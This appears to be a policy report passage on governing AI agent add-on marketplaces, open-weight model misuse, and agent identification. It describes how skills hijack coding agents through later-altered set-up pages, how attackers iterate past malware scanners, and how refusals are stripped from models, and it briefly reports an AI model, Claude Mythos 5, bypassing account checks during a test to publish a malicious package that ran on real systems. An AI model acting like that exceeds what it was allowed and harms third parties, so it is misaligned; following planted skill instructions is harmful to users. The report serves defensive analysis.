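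The last objection is that a developer could use its power against customers that compete with it. Anthropic, for example, sells a coding assistant and also supplies models to companies that sell competing ones. It could use a security rule to make a rival's scaffold work less well, or learn from the rival's prompts. OpenAI's agreement limited its use of customers' content to purposes such as providing the service, enforcing its policies and preventing abuse, but customers have no easy way to check that a developer keeps such a promise.

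Publishing the rules and applying them to the developer's own products would help, but an outside reviewer would help more. EU regulators are the obvious candidates. However, Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act itself pays little attention to malicious misuse of agents, and that most of the detailed requirements are in the voluntary Code of Practice. A regulator or independent auditor could check whether a developer suspends rival builders more often than other customers for similar conduct. It would need to see the evidence behind each suspension, including evidence the developer has good reason to withhold from the customer.

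## What can marketplaces for add-ons check?

A model developer receives only the text that a scaffold sends to its model. An add-on's script can copy files from a laptop without sending the model anything, so the developer may have no record of the theft. A marketplace has a better chance of preventing such theft because it can examine the add-on before anyone installs it. Marketplace rules matter more because the EU's AI Act gives most tool makers no duties of their own.

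### How a harmless add-on becomes harmful

An add-on can pass an honest review and still do harm later, most simply through an update. Merrow's administrator might approve version 1.8 of Larch's test-writing skill and get version 1.9 a month later. Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, automatically update plugins (packages that can contain several skills) by default.

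An add-on can also send the model to a web page for further instructions. The page isn't among the files that the marketplace reviewed, and its owner can rewrite it without changing the add-on. The marketplace may also never see the code that runs on a remote tool server.

How much harm an add-on can do depends on its access. *Plugin4Shell*, a report by the security firm AIR, points out that an AI agent usually has the same access as the employee using it, and that plugins inherit this access by default. A script might therefore find nothing to steal on a reviewer's empty test machine but find the payroll database's password on an employee's laptop.

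### A test skill that passed every scan

AIR demonstrated the web-page problem in a June 2026 experiment (The Hacker News, 2026). The firm wrote a skill that claimed to build web pages with Stitch, a Google design tool, and submitted it to a collection of 156 skills on GitHub. About 36,000 GitHub users had starred the collection, and many people take stars as a sign of quality. The maintainers accepted the skill within a few days, and AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

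The skill told the agent to follow set-up instructions on a website that AIR controlled. At first the link led to Google's genuine instructions. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA passed the skill, and so did the scanners built into skills.sh, a public registry of skills. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to tell agents to run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

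AIR reports that it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on company accounts. Nobody else has confirmed that number, and AIR had a reason to want a high one because it was about to launch its own skill marketplace. It also sells a firewall that checks add-ons (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*).

The evidence for the method is stronger. Three weeks earlier, another security firm, Trail of Bits, had slipped malicious skills past Cisco's scanner, the three scanners on skills.sh and the detector on ClawHub, an open registry for the OpenClaw agent. Trail of Bits concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, while an attacker can keep adjusting the package until it passes.

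### Cloned skills that turned malicious

A real attacker used a similar delay in July. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign. Zenity, like AIR, sells security products for AI agents.

On 2 July 2026 the attacker copied the public code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with a very similar name. By 5 July skills from the copy had installs on skills.sh, and their files were still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker added a set-up guide that led agents to download a program that steals passwords and access keys. One of the skills ranked eighth on the registry's trending list that day.

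By 2 August the install counters for this family of skills totaled more than 1.7 million. The number of victims is unknown and could be far smaller. The counters don't count unique users, so someone who installed six of the skills could add six to the total. Some people also installed the skills before they became malicious.

The main skill files described ordinary tasks. The harmful instructions were in a second document, which the agent was to open only when it needed to install Paperclip. A reviewer who read only the main files would have found nothing wrong.

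The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public store for Python software. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, whereas the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. PyPI still recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July, but the faster detection suggests that skill registries would benefit from the kind of outside scrutiny that older software stores get. Registries could encourage this with little effort by giving researchers a feed of every new and changed skill.

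### How common are malicious skills?

After discarding many false alarms, JFrog counted 969 malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh (*2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union*, 2026). The company published the figure in May in a press release titled *AI Governance Fails as Software Supply Chain Attacks Hit Record Highs*. JFrog has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells a skill scanner as part of a security bundle, described in its *Scanning AI Agent Skills*.

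A count means little without the number of skills examined, and the surveys that give enough data to calculate a percentage disagree widely. Bitdefender's early figure comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Koi Security's figure appears in Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026). The security company Snyk published its figure in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026). Trent describes the largest survey.

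| Survey | Skills examined | Share found malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills from the platform's first few weeks | About 17% |
| Koi Security | 2,857 on ClawHub | 12% (341 skills) |
| Snyk | 3,984 from major marketplaces | 1.9% (76 malicious payloads) |
| Largest survey | Nearly 100,000 | About 0.16% (157 skills) |

The highest figure is about 100 times the lowest. The surveys covered different stores at different times, and they probably didn't all use the same definition of malicious. Snyk, for example, found a critical security problem in 13.4% of its sample, but that category includes mistakes such as leaving a password in a file.

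The true share of malicious skills determines what proportion of the authors blocked by a strict scanner are honest. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In a store of 100,000 skills, 12% of them malicious, it would flag about 11,400 malicious skills and 1,760 harmless ones. If only 0.16% were malicious, it would flag about 150 malicious skills and 2,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong. A store should therefore measure its own share of malicious skills before it lets a scanner block skills without a human check.

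### What the stores promise

Novaknown reported in November 2026 that Anthropic scans add-ons for malware only for customers on its Enterprise plan, and Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* confirms this. Claude examines each third-party skill or plugin when someone in the organisation uploads or edits it, and the result is a pass, a warning or a fail. Since 2 October 2026 the scan has been on by default for Enterprise customers that hadn't already chosen a setting.

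Even for these customers, the scan has large gaps. It doesn't cover tool servers, skills that an organisation already had when it turned scanning on, or organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* says that skills uploaded through the company's API also aren't scanned.

Smaller customers have to do the checking themselves. According to Novaknown, the Team plan is for 2 to 150 people and the Enterprise plan has a minimum of 20 seats, so a company of ten would have to pay for twice as many Enterprise seats as it needs. On the Team plan, administrators can't open the files of skills that their employees create. Under its directory terms, Anthropic "is not obligated to monitor" what developers list.

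Anthropic could probably extend the scan to smaller customers at modest cost, at least for public skills. Most scans take one or two minutes, and Anthropic keeps the results, so a second customer who uploads the same skill gets an answer almost at once. Wider access would give attackers more chances to test their skills against the scanner, but limits on repeated uploads would reduce that risk, and an attacker can already buy an Enterprise plan.

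The open registries also scan add-ons. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Skills Turn OpenClaw Into Malware Delivery Platform* (2026) records that ClawHub's users faced hundreds of malicious skills by early February, which prompted new automated scanning. The table compares cloud company Vercel's skills.sh with Anthropic's plans and Microsoft's extension store for its VS Code editor, as Novaknown describes it.

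| Store | Automatic malware scan | What happens to a malicious add-on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Enterprise plan | Third-party skills and plugins, at each upload or edit | Claude blocks it if the scan detects it, but an authorised person can allow that version |
| Anthropic, Team plan | None | The customer has to find it and remove it |
| skills.sh | Three outside scanners | Vercel removed the skills Zenity reported within 12 hours, but not installed copies |
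| VS Code Marketplace | Every extension | Microsoft blocks it and uninstalls it from users' machines |

A model's developer doesn't always choose the marketplace where users get add-ons. For example, programmers can use DeepSeek's models through other companies' coding tools, and the maker of the tool then decides which add-ons it accepts. A promise from DeepSeek about add-ons would do little for those users.

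### A version lock that nobody checked

The usual defence against harmful updates is to fix, or "pin", each add-on to a reviewed version. The marketplace records a fingerprint of the code it reviewed, and the user's software should install only code with that fingerprint.

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it called Plugin4Shell in how four popular coding assistants (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) installed reviewed plugins. The assistants requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never checked what they had received (Constantin 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). Someone who controlled the online folder that held the plugin's code could supply different code, and the assistant would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. Because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically, a harmless plugin could become malicious without the user clicking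 anything.

The fix is one line of code that compares the two fingerprints and stops the installation if they differ. AIR reported the flaw to the companies in June. By 21 September Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed it, but Microsoft had not, and Google had decided not to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR used its announcement to promote its own marketplace, but the two fixes are good evidence that the flaw was real.

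AIR points out that a marketplace can't fully solve this problem, because the check has to happen in the assistant. Even a perfect review wouldn't have helped a user whose assistant then installed something else. Companies can also add their own check. Anthropic advises them to calculate fingerprints for the skills they have reviewed and compare them at installation, so that they don't have to rely on what the assistant reports.

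### Verified publishers and signatures

A store can check a publisher's identity before listing its add-ons. This would probably have hindered the attacker in Zenity's case, who depended on a name that looked like Paperclip's. Even without identity documents, a store could have a person review any new publisher whose name closely resembles a popular one before listing its add-ons.

Verification would have done less against AIR's test skill, which relied on the reputation of the collection that accepted it. Verification can also go out of date. AIR reports that 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, were hijacked through takeovers of the online folders that held them. A store should therefore check again whenever control of an add-on changes.

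Email and phone checks are weak. Trent describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 got around both to open a PyPI account during a security test in which it was mistakenly left connected to the internet. It then published a malicious package, which ran on 15 real systems.

A publisher can digitally sign a file with a secret key, and the user's software then checks the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the file since it was signed. Microsoft's store signs every VS Code extension, but Claude add-ons have no signatures, according to Novaknown. A valid signature shows only that the file was signed with the publisher's key and has not changed since. The publisher may be dishonest, or someone may have stolen the key.

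### A fresh review after each change

Anthropic tells companies to treat every update to a skill as a new deployment that needs a full security review. Its software can help enforce this for skills that employees share. If an organisation requires review, everyone stays on the approved version until a reviewer accepts the next one, according to Anthropic's help pages.

A store with the same rule would have had a good chance of catching the cloned Paperclip skills on 11 July, provided the reviewer read the new set-up guide. However, updates that fix security flaws would have to wait in the same queue. A store could let these fixes through after an automatic scan and have a person review them within a few days.

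AIR's test would have got around the rule, since the skill's files never changed. A store could close that gap by requiring authors to include all instructions and code in the files they submit. Skills could still fetch facts such as exchange rates, but a web page that is supposed to contain facts can also contain instructions, so the scaffold would have to limit what the agent could do after reading the page.

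Malware scans also aren't designed to find honest mistakes. Anthropic warns that its scan won't catch a skill that does something unintended without being malicious. The change that made Larch's skill skip slow tests would probably have passed the scan, because plenty of good test scripts do the same. A plain list of changes would have been more useful to Merrow, though the author has to write it and the administrator has to read it.

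### Narrow permissions

Permissions limit the damage from what a review misses. Larch's test-writing skill needs to read the payroll program and run tests, but it doesn't need internet access or the passwords saved on Dana's laptop. If the skill had to declare the access it needs and Larch blocked everything else, a malicious version would have much less to steal and no easy way to send it anywhere.

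Limiting access works well for a skill's scripts, which the laptop can run in a sealed-off area with only the files they need. It is harder for the skill's written instructions, because they are only one part of the model's input. When an output contains a request to open a password file, the scaffold can't reliably trace the request to a particular part of that input. It is safer to limit the whole session, so that adding a skill never gives the model more access than the current task needs.

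Anthropic recommends considering the combined risk of a skill that uses both file-reading and network tools, since together they can send private data out. The same risk arises when one add-on reads files and another connects to the internet. A marketplace that reviews each add-on separately can't check for this risk, because only the deployer knows which add-ons it has installed together.

### Recall and notice

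Removing an add-on from a store protects only people who haven't installed it yet. After Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, took down the cloned skills, users still had to delete their own copies, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Many may not have known they needed to.

A store can go further. Microsoft, for example, can uninstall VS Code extensions remotely, but this power can also cause harm. If a store wrongly recalled the test-writing skill, Merrow's programmers might lose it in the middle of an urgent repair, and an attacker who took over the recall system could disable security tools. It would be safer to switch the add-on off, keep a copy for investigators and let an administrator restore it after reading the reason for the recall.

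Recalling an add-on also can't undo a theft. Zenity Labs advises anyone whose computer might have run the malicious code to replace every password and key that the agent could reach. A useful notice would therefore state which versions were harmful, between which dates, and what they could have taken. To send one, the store needs a way to contact the people who installed the add-on. Free registries often don't require an account to download, and their users may not want to create one. The assistant could instead regularly download a list of recalled add-ons' fingerprints and compare them with what is installed, without identifying the user to the store.

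### Who governs a shared format?

Many companies' products can use the same skill because they share a format, Agent Skills. Anthropic created it and transferred it to a foundation in October 2026, as it had done with the Model Context Protocol the year before. The transfer should make it harder for one company to change the format to suit its own products. Each store can still decide what to list, scan and remove, because the transfer doesn't put the foundation in charge of the stores.

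The foundation, unlike any single store, could still add standard fields for the publisher, the version, the permissions a skill needs and any outside addresses it uses. A skill's author would fill them in once, and every store and assistant could read them. Without a shared format, Codex might be unable to interpret a permission declared for Claude Code.

The foundation could also test the software that installs skills. Plugin4Shell affected four companies' products, and a simple shared test would have revealed it by offering the assistant code that doesn't match the recorded fingerprint and checking whether the assistant rejects it. If the foundation controls the format's name, it could reserve that name for products that pass.

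The companies with the most influence over a technical standard are usually the ones that would have to do the extra work it requires. The Model Context Protocol, for instance, recommends several protections but largely leaves builders to decide whether to use them. A customer as large as a government could change this by refusing to buy products that fail the test.

### Strict review and small authors

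The strictest policy would be for a person to read every add-on and every update. Suppose a store has 100,000 skills and each review takes an hour. The first round would occupy about 60 full-time reviewers for a year. If authors updated every skill once a month and each update also took an hour to review, the store would need about 700 reviewers. A free registry couldn't pay for that, and a commercial one would probably pass the cost on to authors.

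Large companies could pay a fee and wait several weeks for review, but a student who wrote a useful script in an afternoon might not bother. Some authors also have good reasons not to publish their names. If these authors left, users would lose harmless add-ons and might turn to copies on sites with no review. Strict review could also favour the store's owner if it sells add-ons that don't have to wait.

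But weak review hurts small authors too. Malicious copies of their add-ons take their users and damage their reputations, and a company may block every author it doesn't know after one bad experience. A stranger used the name of Paperclip's real developers to steal passwords, though the developers had done nothing wrong.

A store can reduce the conflict by matching the review to the risk. Anthropic already rates a skill as a high concern if it contains scripts, connects to the internet or uses tool servers. A skill that contains only text without links could go through a free automatic scan, while one that runs code with access to passwords would wait for a person to review it. Popularity should also count, since a skill on the trending list can do more damage than one with ten users. People could check each trending skill, and recheck it after every change while it stays on the list, because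 these skills are only a small fraction of the store. The cloned Paperclip skills would have qualified for this check on the day they turned malicious.

Authors who want privacy could identify themselves to the store but not to the public. The store could waive fees for free add-ons and instead charge the companies that use them, since those companies have the most to lose from a bad one. An author whose add-on fails the store's checks should get a reason and be able to appeal to a human reviewer, though the reason may have to be general enough that an attacker can't use it to pass next time.

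## What can be done once a model's weights are public?

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of the controls it has over a hosted model. It can't read requests, close accounts or limit fine-tuning on other people's machines. It can't recall downloaded copies either. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback".

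Other controls remain. Before release, the developer can choose what to train the model on and whether to publish it. The developer can also forbid certain uses in the licence. Websites can refuse to host harmful versions, companies that run the model for others can filter requests, and prosecutors can charge people who use it to commit crimes.

Image models offer the best evidence on how well these controls work. People have published many altered versions since 2022, and one common misuse, making sexual images of real people without their consent, has identifiable victims.

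### Almost 35,000 models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, examines deepfake models, which generate realistic images of an identifiable person. Most are small files of extra weights that are trained on photographs of the person and work only with a full image model. The researchers collected data on every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models.

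They found 34,439 such models, with about 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A separate survey, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), counted 33,804 Civitai models of real people.

The Oxford researchers then looked at two popular families of open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out rarely downloaded versions and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, using their names and descriptions.

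| Site and model family | Versions examined | Made to depict a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 (0.3%) |
| Hugging Face, Flux | 1,286 | 186 (14.5%) |
| Civitai, Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 799 (11%) |
| Civitai, Flux | 3,072 | 1,085 (35%) |

About 96% of these deepfake models depicted women. The comparison between the sites is less reliable because the Civitai sample included only the small add-on files that most deepfake models use.

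For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't generate any images, so they had to infer each model's purpose from its labels. Few labels were openly sexual, but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. Download counts also don't measure how many images people made. The study is strong evidence that deepfake models were easy to get, but much weaker evidence of how many people they harmed.

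Judging by these counts, a site should start with its most active uploaders and most popular models. One user had uploaded 975 of the Civitai models. The 100 most popular models accounted for nearly a tenth of all downloads, and a moderator could check them in a day or two. The remaining downloads were spread over more than 34,000 models, which would need automated checks.

### A ban that came from the card companies

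Civitai changed its rules within months of the study, mainly because it was losing its card processor, which cut it off from 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On 22 May, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person, however innocent. It said this was a condition of continuing talks with specialist payment companies. Civitai also cited new laws in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

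Payment companies could press Civitai because it sold memberships and a currency for generating images. They had little leverage over the uploaders, who had earned only about $1,500 in tips from all the "Celebrity" models, or roughly four cents a model. Another site, Tensor.Art, restricted sexual and celebrity models under similar pressure, as described in 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. But this pressure has limits because sites can find other ways to get paid, and Civitai began accepting cryptocurrency, according to Catenaa's *Civitai Adds Crypto After Card Ban on AI Content*.

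Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their files before it deleted them. Users organised an archive and put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the number the Oxford team counted, so the ban may have made most of the models harder to find, but copies also survive elsewhere. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, cites archived pages for models once on Civitai.

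None of these counts measures whether people made fewer abusive images after the ban. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms that people often use for abusive models and found over 29,000 matches. Many could be harmless, because some of the search terms were ordinary words.

### The two sites' rules

Hugging Face's content policy is dated April 2025, and ConductAtlas last captured it in October 2026 (ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*). The table compares it with Civitai's rules, including the May 2025 ban.

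| Type of model | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Depicts a real person | Banned without that person's explicit consent | Banned, even if nothing about it is sexual |
| Makes sexual images of invented adults | No general ban | No general ban |
| Makes sexual images of minors | Banned | Banned, along with all photorealistic images of minors |
| Has had its safeguards removed | Banned if designed for purposes such as writing malicious code | Not covered by the May 2025 ban |

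Civitai's rule on real people is easier to enforce than Hugging Face's because moderators only have to decide whether the person exists, not also whether they consented. But the rule also prevents an actor from sharing a model of their own face. Hugging Face could get much of the same benefit by requiring uploaders to submit proof of consent, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest. None of the model descriptions they examined mentioned consent.

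Enforcing a platform's rules matters more than how they are worded. Hugging Face already banned models of people who hadn't consented, but the Oxford team still found almost 200 there, and the ban didn't stop the 5,000 from Civitai. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models there with file names that stated a pornographic purpose and named a celebrity. A simple search would have caught those. Civitai, by contrast, blocked about 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and the Oxford team found no models there designed to make photorealistic images of minors.

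The rules are vaguest for language models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 of these in July 2026. In October the company removed one that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but left up others with similar descriptions and didn't explain the difference. One developer of software for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the software simply makes a model answer questions, which isn't malicious in itself. A security engineer might want such a model to test an employer's network.

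GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* judges a project by factors such as how its makers have configured and marketed it. This works for the most blatant cases, but its main effect is to make uploaders write blander descriptions. A site could also test how popular models behave and require a verified account to download any that readily give substantial help with an attack. People who can already remove a model's safeguards would get around this, but many others rely on finding a version with the safeguards already removed.

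### When someone else runs the model

Many people who misuse an open-weight model do so through a website that runs it for them, without downloading it. The website's operator can see and block their requests, much as a developer can when it hosts its own model. On Hugging Face Spaces, for example, anyone can publish a small app that visitors use in a browser.

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports an audit of Spaces done for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. The researchers collected the most-liked apps for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these apps checked their output for explicit content, and none checked what users submitted. The researchers also tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing apps, using an AI-generated picture of a person. Seven of the nine models returned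 a version with clothing removed after one plain request.

Bouchaud and Semenzin published image-editing apps that recorded requests and returned only an error message, to see what people asked for. The apps received 1,081 different requests in a week, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Just 3.6% of all requests involved recognisable people, so a rule that protects only celebrities would miss most of the people affected.

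The researchers call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise the apps as sexual. That seems too confident, since people whose requests fail elsewhere may try every new app they find, which would raise the share of sexual requests on an unknown app. Another language model sorted the requests, though the researchers checked a sample, and they couldn't tell how many pictures showed real people. Even if the true share were half as large, it would justify a filter.

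An output filter would also be easy to add. The few apps that checked their output mostly used one written for Stable Diffusion, and Hugging Face could apply a similar one to every image app it runs. Some users would switch to running models on their own computers, but others lack the equipment or the skill.

Politicians took up the findings quickly. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter dated 30 July raising them with Hugging Face's chief executive. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children referred the company to the European Commission and the French media regulator.

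### Licences, guidance and criminal law

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer usually can't see what people do with a downloaded model. The licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion listed forbidden uses and required anyone who shared an altered version to pass the list on. Someone willing to break the law by sharing abusive images is unlikely to obey a licence. Licences work better against companies, which have customers and assets to lose, and they give a hosting site another reason to remove a model. The attribution clause for Kimi K2.5 relied on the same kind of pressure.

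In 2024 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, published *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a workshop held with GitHub. It divided the work of reducing risk among the organisations that train, adapt and host open models and those that build applications with them. This usefully corrected the idea that everything depends on the original developer, but the guidance was voluntary.

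Binding rules have since addressed some of the same issues, including the AI Act's duties for model developers. The Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that are designed to make intimate images of people without their consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. Bouchaud and Semenzin say the ban takes effect on 2 December 2026. It seems to fit an app on Spaces better than a file of weights, because the Act treats models and systems separately.

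Laws against the harmful act apply whichever model someone used. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize producing and publicly sharing sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 websites hosting deepfake videos of about 1,200 people, the largest known seizure of its kind, according to Bradbury (2026), *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA*.

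Such action can take a large collection offline without restricting anyone's legitimate use of a model. But it usually comes after the victims have suffered, and police may never learn of images that someone makes and keeps at home. Closing one site can also send its users to another. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) argues that this material survives such disruptions.

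### Can safeguards survive modification?

Developers wouldn't need to rely as much on hosts and police if they could build in a safeguard that modifiers couldn't remove, a property researchers call tamper resistance. The usual safeguard, training a finished model to refuse harmful requests, is weak because the model still has the harmful knowledge and further training can bring it out again.

To keep dangerous knowledge out of language models from the start, O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text. The filtered models withstood a much larger amount of deliberate retraining than models with safeguards added after training, but they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

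*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on that result. It argues that how quickly a model relearns something depends on the information it lacks, the related knowledge it still has, and the way it expresses its calculations. For example, a model trained without text about a particular weapon may still have enough general knowledge of biology to learn about it quickly.

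For example, suppose one model multiplies its input by a weight of 6, and another multiplies it by a weight of 60 and then by 0.1, so their outputs are identical. Raising the 6 to 7 changes the output ten times as much as raising the 60 to 61, so the second model appears more resistant to retraining even though it contains the same knowledge.

The 2026 study used a change of this general kind to reproduce the apparent resistance, with few resources, in a model trained on unfiltered data. It concludes that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own. This weakens the case for relying on filtered data to keep rare, dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models. Filtering may still help against people who use a model without modifying it, but a developer shouldn't publish a model assuming that nobody can restore the knowledge that was filtered out.

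Such claims have been hard to compare because researchers choose their own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. Developers have been slow to run tests like these before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it to be harmful as a test before release.

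### Openness and a lead of a few months

Huang (2026) argues in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that open models let companies, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training every model from scratch. Huang runs Nvidia, which has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells the chips that people run them on. But the argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's motives, since a builder that can switch to an open-weight model is in a better position when a closed developer raises its prices or suspends its account.

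Local control matters to customers like Merrow. If Larch ran on an open-weight model on Merrow's own server, the payroll records in the model's input wouldn't have to go to a cloud company, and no host could replace the model overnight. But Merrow would have to detect misuse by itself. Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. In the research on tamper resistance, for example, people could question the filtering result because they had models to study.

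Concern about misuse grows as models become more capable. *TamperBench* puts leading open-weight models only several months behind closed ones. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, on known flaws in web browsers. The model produced working attacks in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request.

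A short lag between closed and open models supports arguments both for and against releasing weights. An open model adds less new ability to the world if a closed one can already do the same dangerous things. But closed models come with filters and account bans, which an attacker can avoid by downloading an equally capable open model a few months later. Controls on closed models therefore mainly delay attackers. The delay is valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws first. It is less valuable against biological weapons, where a few months may not be enough to prepare a defence.

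Keeping all weights private would be a poor response. It would take useful tools away from many people to prevent misuse that hosts can often reduce by less drastic means, and one country's ban wouldn't bind developers elsewhere. But publication is the one step a developer can't reverse, so it should come last. A developer could offer a new model through an API for several months to see how people misuse it, while having outsiders try to strip the safeguards and restore any missing knowledge. If the altered version would give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer should keep the weights private, however well the unaltered model behaves.

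## How can a deployed system be identified and its changes tracked?

A company that hosts a model can tell which account sent each request, but a website that an AI agent visits, or a person the agent harms, often can't tell which system acted or who runs it. Even a customer who knows the system's name may not know that one of its parts changed last week. Outsiders need an identifier attached to the agent's actions, and investigators need a dated history of the system.

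### What an agent identifier would contain

An aircraft's tail number lets an inspector look up that plane's repairs and accidents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI. Each identifier would have one code for the system and one for the "instance", which is roughly a single user's session. Dana's session with Larch might have the identifier larch-4.2:58201. The identifier would also contain or link to a description of the system, a list of incidents involving the system, and the identifiers of any sessions that started this session or were started by it.

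Suppose Larch malfunctions and sends a tax office's website thousands of faulty requests. The office could block session 58201 without blocking Larch's other users, and alert whoever issued the identifier. If other sites reported the same identifier, the issuer could find the session and shut it down. Blocking an API key would protect only the site that blocked it.

A victim would usually need someone else's help to trace the agent responsible. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, a criminal's agent starts several other agents, possibly through different companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each agent's identifier. When victims complain, police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could trace network addresses instead, so identifiers might only save time here.

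Under the proposal, the organisation that runs an AI system for its users would issue the identifiers. That is simple for ChatGPT, where OpenAI supplies both the model and the product. It is harder for Larch because the host runs the model but may not know which session a request belongs to, and the scaffold runs on Merrow's laptops. The builder seems the best issuer because it knows which scaffold and model it has combined. A system would get a new identifier when its underlying model changes, and a fine-tuned version would link to the original. The same logic would require a new identifier whenever an add-on changes, but the builder may not know when the author of an add-on such as the ticket server has rewritten it.

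*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests a simpler option, an identifier that shows only that some agent was involved. *AICID* (2026) describes a narrower one, a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to research papers. Each system gets a permanent code and a public page, which should name its base model, version and human operator. The case for identifiers still rests largely on hypothetical scenarios, and Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, mainly for agents that move money or contact people.

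### A signed web request, step by step

Anyone can put a false name in a plain text label, but a digital signature is much harder to fake. RFC 9421, a 2024 Internet Engineering Task Force standard, describes how to sign a web request. Suppose Larch needs the current overtime rates from a labour ministry's website, and the builder's server makes the request.

1. The builder creates a matched pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
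2. The builder's server chooses which parts of the request to sign, such as the ministry's web address, the page and the type of request. It adds the time, an expiry time one minute later and the name of the key.
3. The server writes these parts out in a fixed format and uses the private key to calculate a signature from them.
4. It sends the request with two extra fields. One lists the signed parts, and the other contains the signature.
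5. The ministry's server rebuilds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature with the public key.
6. The ministry applies its own rules. It might give signed agents normal access and limit how often unidentified software can load the page.

As with a signed add-on, a valid signature proves only that someone with the builder's private key signed those parts of the request and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't prove that Dana asked for the page or show which model is running. If hidden text on a web page hijacks Larch, Larch's harmful requests will still carry valid signatures. The signature doesn't protect unsigned parts of a request, so the sender of a payment request should include a fingerprint of the contents among the signed parts.

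The builder has to decide where to keep the private key. If it put the same key on every customer's laptop, one programmer could copy it and sign anything as Larch. Signing on the builder's own server is safer, but the builder then learns which sites its customers' agents visit.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Only one of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index signed its requests. Companies have a commercial reason to leave their agents unidentified, because a website can easily block an agent that identifies itself.

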